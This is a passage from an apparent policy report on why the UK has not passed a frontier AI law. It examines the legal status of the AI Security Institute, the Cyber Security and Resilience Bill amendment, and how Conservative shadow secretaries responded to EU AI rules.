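| Put AISI on a statutory footing | No Act | Ministers decide AISI's name, remit and department |

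Because there is no Act, Kyle could change AISI's name and remit, and Burnham could move it to the Cabinet Office, without a vote in Parliament. AISI has so far benefited from ministers' goodwill, and the November 2026 Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. But a less interested minister could reverse that support just as easily.

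The closest thing to a binding rule is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November. The bill would bring data centres under tougher security rules, which might help protect models stored in Britain. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with a consultation and detailed regulations to follow.

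Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, reads the amendment much more broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. If Smith is right, the bill could deliver part of Kyle's testing duty. But the power would depend on who used the model, so it would not require a company to report a training run. Burnham told MPs that the bill does not fully deal with the problems AI raises.

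Labour acted on the other half of its manifesto sentence, the promise to ban sexually explicit deepfakes. Narayan's list of his achievements included a ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent.

### The reasons for waiting

Ministers have seldom said directly why the bill has not appeared, and their reasons are scattered across answers and speeches. The reason they give most often is that AI should be regulated at the point of use. This fails as an argument against a frontier law, because Clark and Lloyd both said that the approach suits *most* AI systems, and Labour's pledge was about the few it suits badly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

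AISI's voluntary access to models is a better argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Few governments can do this, and AISI gained the ability without a law. But Narayan also said that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before their release, at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland and then at the United Nations in New York. Ministers would hardly have needed to do this if the access had been secure. In 2023 Labour's Matt Rodda asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, and the Labour government still has no legal answer.

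Narayan told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. On the same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told developers they should not release a system if they could not control its risks, but no frontier AI law would let him stop a developer that did.

A fair objection is that most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could release its models late in Britain or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. The risk is real, but the gap between Britain, which has no frontier law, and the EU, which has one, is only four percentage points. Rules on data protection and competition may account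 for some of that gap.

Narayan himself made a stranger argument against a bill at Labour's conference in the autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right about training, people in Britain would still be exposed to models that companies train abroad.

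Burnham's case for agreeing international principles first has some force, since a risk that starts in a Californian data centre is largely beyond Parliament's reach, and common rules would be easier for companies to follow. But the political conditions for agreement are poor. In September, Donald Trump told a United Nations meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the same meeting, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control, Wingate (2026) reported that month in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

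Britain could both legislate for the companies that operate in the country and argue for the same rules at the G20, whose summit is in November 2027. If ministers waited for the summit before starting a bill, and the bill took a year, which Michelle Donelan once told MPs is how long a law usually needs, the duties Kyle called urgent in 2023 would become law in late 2028 at the earliest. An election is due by 2029. Burnham accepted that governments might have to begin putting safeguards in place before the summit.

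## The Conservative shadow secretaries, 2024–2026

All three Conservatives who shadowed the science department opposed bringing Britain under the EU's AI rules. They said much less about Labour's promised law for frontier developers, and none appears to have said what legal status AISI should have.

| Holder | Frontier AI bill | AISI's status | EU AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Griffith | Attacked Labour's plan as "EU-style regulations on AI" | No known statement | Against |
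| Alan Mak | Wanted regulation to be "a last resort"; no known statement on the bill itself | No known statement | Against; asked Labour to rule out alignment |
| Julia Lopez | No known statement | No known statement | Against; asked Labour to guarantee that Britain would not align with the AI Act |

This is partly because Labour never published a bill, or even a consultation paper, so the shadow secretaries had no text to respond to. A Conservative who disliked the idea of a bill also had little reason to complain that it was late.

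### Griffith and "EU-style" rules

Griffith had been a minister in the department until the election. He began with written questions, which Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Griffith* collects. In three of them, dated 22 July 2024, he asked whether Peter Kyle had discussed AI legislation with Cabinet colleagues, the EU's AI Act with European ministers, and "expanded AI regulation" with his American counterpart. The department pointed to the King's Speech each time, and in one answer said it would consult the public before legislating.

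All three questions were about whom Kyle had spoken to. Griffith could have asked which models the law would cover or who would enforce it, since Labour had not said.

That summer, Griffith wrote in ConservativeHome, a website for party supporters, that Labour had made three wrong moves on technology in three weeks: confirming that it "intends to impose EU-style regulations on AI", cutting investment in computing, and talking about new bans on online content that is legal offline.

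Whether the label was fair depends on which part of the EU's AI Act he meant. Much of the Act regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on others, such as recruitment tools. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

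Labour did not plan to copy the EU's rules on uses of AI. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), a statement to Parliament on 26 July, Kyle said the new law would "avoid creating new rules for those using AI" and apply only to the small number of companies developing the most powerful models. But in opposition he had proposed advance notice, safety testing and information security, requirements close to those in the EU's chapter on models. So "EU-style" reasonably described what Labour wanted from frontier developers, but it was misleading about everyone else, since businesses that only used AI would have faced no new rules.

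Griffith could have developed the point on 2 September 2024, when Kyle opened a Commons debate on technology in public services. According to the transcript in Streetguide's *Technology in Public Services* (2024), Kyle promised "binding regulations on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems. Griffith spoke next and did not mention the regulations. He spent much of his speech on a senior civil service appointment and its links to a Labour donation, until a Liberal Democrat MP remarked that he had come to hear about technology.

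Griffith then turned to the £1.3 billion of computing projects that Labour had just dropped: an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource, a group of powerful machines for researchers. He had already accused Labour of having "lower ambitions" for the technology sector, in a post quoted in The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*.

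Earlier in the debate, Kyle had told another Conservative MP that he could not cut a project to which the last government had never allocated a penny. He then asked Griffith whether the supercomputer had been fully funded. Griffith said the money would have come from UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, which receives nearly £9 billion a year. He also assumed that budget would grow, as the Conservative manifesto had promised. Kyle had the stronger argument on the accounting, because a funder that could afford a project has not necessarily set money aside for it. Griffith had a good case that the machine was valuable, and Labour revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025.

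Griffith does not seem to have returned to the subject of binding rules that autumn. Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Griffith* records that he questioned Kyle again in mid-October about the same appointment.

### Mak and regulation as a last resort

Mak made his main statement on AI on 13 January 2025, when Kyle presented the AI Opportunities Action Plan to the Commons. In the plan, Matt Clifford, a former adviser to Sunak, made 50 recommendations for building more computing power and using AI more widely.

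In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan Debate* (2025), Mak credited the Conservatives with having "kept Britain out of the EU's anti-growth regulatory regime". He asked Kyle to rule out aligning with the EU on AI. Kyle did not answer and instead talked about Clifford and the supercomputer.

Mak also told MPs that even President Macron had rejected the EU's approach. Macron did warn in 2023 that Europe might regulate things it would no longer invent, but France voted for the Act a few months later.

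The rest of Mak's reply was mostly about tax, energy, spending and the number of new public bodies. He complained that the plan was three months late but did not mention the promised consultation on binding rules, which was also missing.

Mak came closest to stating a general view the next day in a City AM article, *Labour is squandering Britain's lead on the AI revolution*. He called staying out of the AI Act "a Brexit benefit" and urged Keir Starmer to make sure that "regulation is a last resort rather than a first". This leaves room for a law if everything else fails. Sunak's government had listed the conditions under which it would consider one, but Mak did not say whether he still accepted them.

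Mak mentioned the Bletchley summit in the Commons as a Conservative achievement, in the same sentence as the size of Britain's AI market. He did not mention AISI, which the same government had founded. It is unclear how he reacted when Kyle renamed AISI a month later.

### Lopez, the AI Act and Grok

Lopez held the post longest, but frontier AI took up little of her time in Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Julia Lopez* lists 20 sessions in which she spoke as shadow secretary up to 1 July 2026. Digital identity, social media and life sciences come up repeatedly, but no session was specifically about frontier models or AISI. She did speak for the party in debates on technology sovereignty and UK-based technology companies on consecutive days in March 2026.

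Lopez made her clearest statement on AI rules on 20 May 2026, a week after a King's Speech that contained no AI bill. Labour was then working on a "reset" of relations with the EU, and she asked Liz Kendall to guarantee that Britain "will not align with any EU tech rules, including the AI Act" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). Kendall replied that the government wanted a closer relationship with Europe and would keep its "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach to regulation.

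Lopez said this was not a clear answer. She claimed that technology ministers were privately briefing that Britain must not lose its "Brexit freedoms" on AI, data and agricultural technology, and asked Kendall to admit that Brexit had given the country a competitive advantage. Kendall said she never got involved in briefings, and listed government investments, including a £500 million sovereign AI fund.

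Lopez was right that she had not got her guarantee, though Kendall did not say anything that amounted to a plan to adopt the AI Act. Kendall also said that British technology and AI companies had raised more venture capital in the past year than those of France and Germany combined. This somewhat supported Lopez's case, but it is weak evidence that Brexit gave Britain an advantage in AI regulation, because Britain led Europe in venture capital before the Act existed.

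Lopez took a similar interest in the technology agreement Britain and the United States had signed in September 2025. In December she told the Commons that Donald Trump had put it "on ice", and Parallel Parliament's *Julia Lopez* lists three written questions she asked in February 2026 about restarting it. The agreement covered cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart, but she asked about the negotiations and a ministerial working group and did not mention AISI.

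Lopez accepted a limit on AI in January 2026, after people had used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to undress women and children in photographs. She told the Commons on 12 January that the public was right to be outraged and that using AI in this way without consent "is wrong". But Pearce (2026), in *Moment Tory MP lashes out in the Commons after Labour announced crackdown*, a report for GB News, writes that she also challenged Kendall's crackdown and attacked Labour for failing to deport illegal migrants.

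Osborne Clarke noted that the Conservatives' 2024 manifesto promised a law against sexualised deepfakes. In February 2026 Lopez also defended a Conservative amendment in the Lords to keep under-16s off social media. So she was willing to use the law against technology companies when people were already being harmed. A frontier AI law, by contrast, would have to apply to a model before anyone had been hurt, and she does not seem to have said what she thought of that.

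She was more sceptical about what new laws could do for cyber security. In the January debate on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, she said, "We can pass as many regulations as we like", but added that many of the holes came down to human frailty. Ministers later added an AI amendment to the bill.

### Badenoch, Burnham and the Lords

Kemi Badenoch, the party leader, made the general case against regulation at a conference in Westminster on 6 July 2026. Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch: AI firms 'won't come here' if Britain overregulates*, reports that she compared AI with the internet of the early to mid-1990s and said Britain had to be able to keep AI companies. "The cat's out of the bag," she said. "We can't control it."

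In context, she seems to have meant that Britain could not stop AI from spreading and should attract the companies that build it. She was not talking about systems that escape human control. The remark is still a poor argument against a frontier law like the one Kyle had proposed. He wanted developers to give notice and hand over their safety data, which a government can require without controlling the technology, and he never said he wanted to stop development.

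In the remarks Koopman quotes, Badenoch also did not name a rule that was driving companies away. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time. She quantified only one obstacle, the cost of electricity, which she said was four times as high for British industry as for American industry.

Four months later Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It is unclear how Lopez or the party leadership responded. Self (2026), in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*, quotes no Conservative, but that may only be because Burnham was answering questions from the Liaison Committee, where the opposition front bench does not have the right of reply it has after a statement to the Commons.

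At least one prominent Conservative in the Lords, the backbencher Lord Holmes, has supported an AI law. He introduced a bill to create an AI authority while Sunak was still prime minister. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024) records the March 2024 debate, where Viscount Camrose replied to Holmes for the government. The government had just decided against early legislation. Camrose became an opposition spokesman after the election. It is not clear whether he or any other Conservative frontbencher in the Lords has since taken a position on Labour's frontier bill or on AISI's status.

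### What they kept from Sunak and what they dropped

Griffith and Mak shared Sunak's enthusiasm for public spending on computing. The Conservatives had promised in their 2024 manifesto to spend more than £1.5 billion on large computing clusters and research into the safe and responsible use of AI, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Mak also defended the "proportionate regulatory base" that the Conservatives had left behind, which in practice meant relying on existing regulators. The Conservatives had not passed an AI law, and their manifesto had not proposed one.

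The other half of Sunak's policy concerned future legislation. His government had written that every country would eventually need to legislate, and it had set conditions for doing so. It may even have started, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright cites a Financial Times report that the government was beginning to write obligations for the most sophisticated models. None of the three shadow secretaries seems to have repeated or disowned the idea that a law would one day be necessary.

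Sunak's conditions at least set out what ministers would look at. It is hard to tell from his successors' statements what evidence, if any, would persuade a future Conservative government to regulate frontier developers.

### The case against a British frontier law

The best argument for the Conservative position is about investment and access. Frontier developers can choose where to hire and release their models. Britain is a small part of their market, so it has little leverage over them and a good deal to lose. Britain had no frontier AI law in the first half of 2026, and Koopman cites figures from HSBC Innovation Banking and Dealroom showing that its startups raised $17 billion in venture capital in that period, including a record $12.6 billion for AI companies.

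Labour has begun to make the same argument. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Lopez currently shadows Reynolds, so she may have little to oppose on this point.

The Conservatives have a good constitutional argument against aligning with the EU. Britain no longer has a vote on EU law, so promising to follow the AI Act would mean accepting any later version that the member states and the European Parliament agreed. It would also extend the Act's rules on uses of AI to British companies that sell only at home, whereas those that sell in the EU already have to follow them there.

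The third argument is that rules would date quickly. Sunak's government had warned, in a passage that Norton Rose Fulbright quotes, that binding measures introduced too soon could "quickly become out of date". The EU's computing-power threshold, for example, is ten times lower than the one in President Biden's 2023 order, and by 2026 developers were far exceeding it when training their largest models. Until the Commission changes the threshold, which it has the power to do, the Act will cover more and more models that are far from the frontier.

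These arguments are much stronger against the whole AI Act than against the law Labour had promised. Most of the $12.6 billion presumably went to companies that would never have come under Labour's rules. Whether a frontier developer would hold back a model depends on what the law requires. A developer that sells in the EU already has to test its largest models and document the results for the Commission, so giving Britain the same information would cost little extra. Lopez's demand that Britain align with no EU technology rules would seem to exclude this option, which may be the cheapest for the companies she wants to attract.

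Britain could use its freedom to diverge from the EU to pass a different law, one that requires reports from frontier developers but leaves out the EU's rules on how AI is used. Griffith's phrase "EU-style" conflated these two kinds of rules, and neither Mak nor Lopez seems to have distinguished between them.

The argument for waiting has become harder to defend since AISI wrote to Burnham in November 2026. In the letter, which Self quotes, AISI's directors warn that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI progress "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for such evidence before starting a bill will act too late.

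But the same letter partly supports the Conservative worry about premature rules. The directors write that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety methods will be good enough for much stronger models. A law that required developers to use a particular technique might therefore make them spend money on something that does not work. Duties to report training runs and disclose test results carry less of this risk, because the government would learn what developers had found without fixing the method in law.
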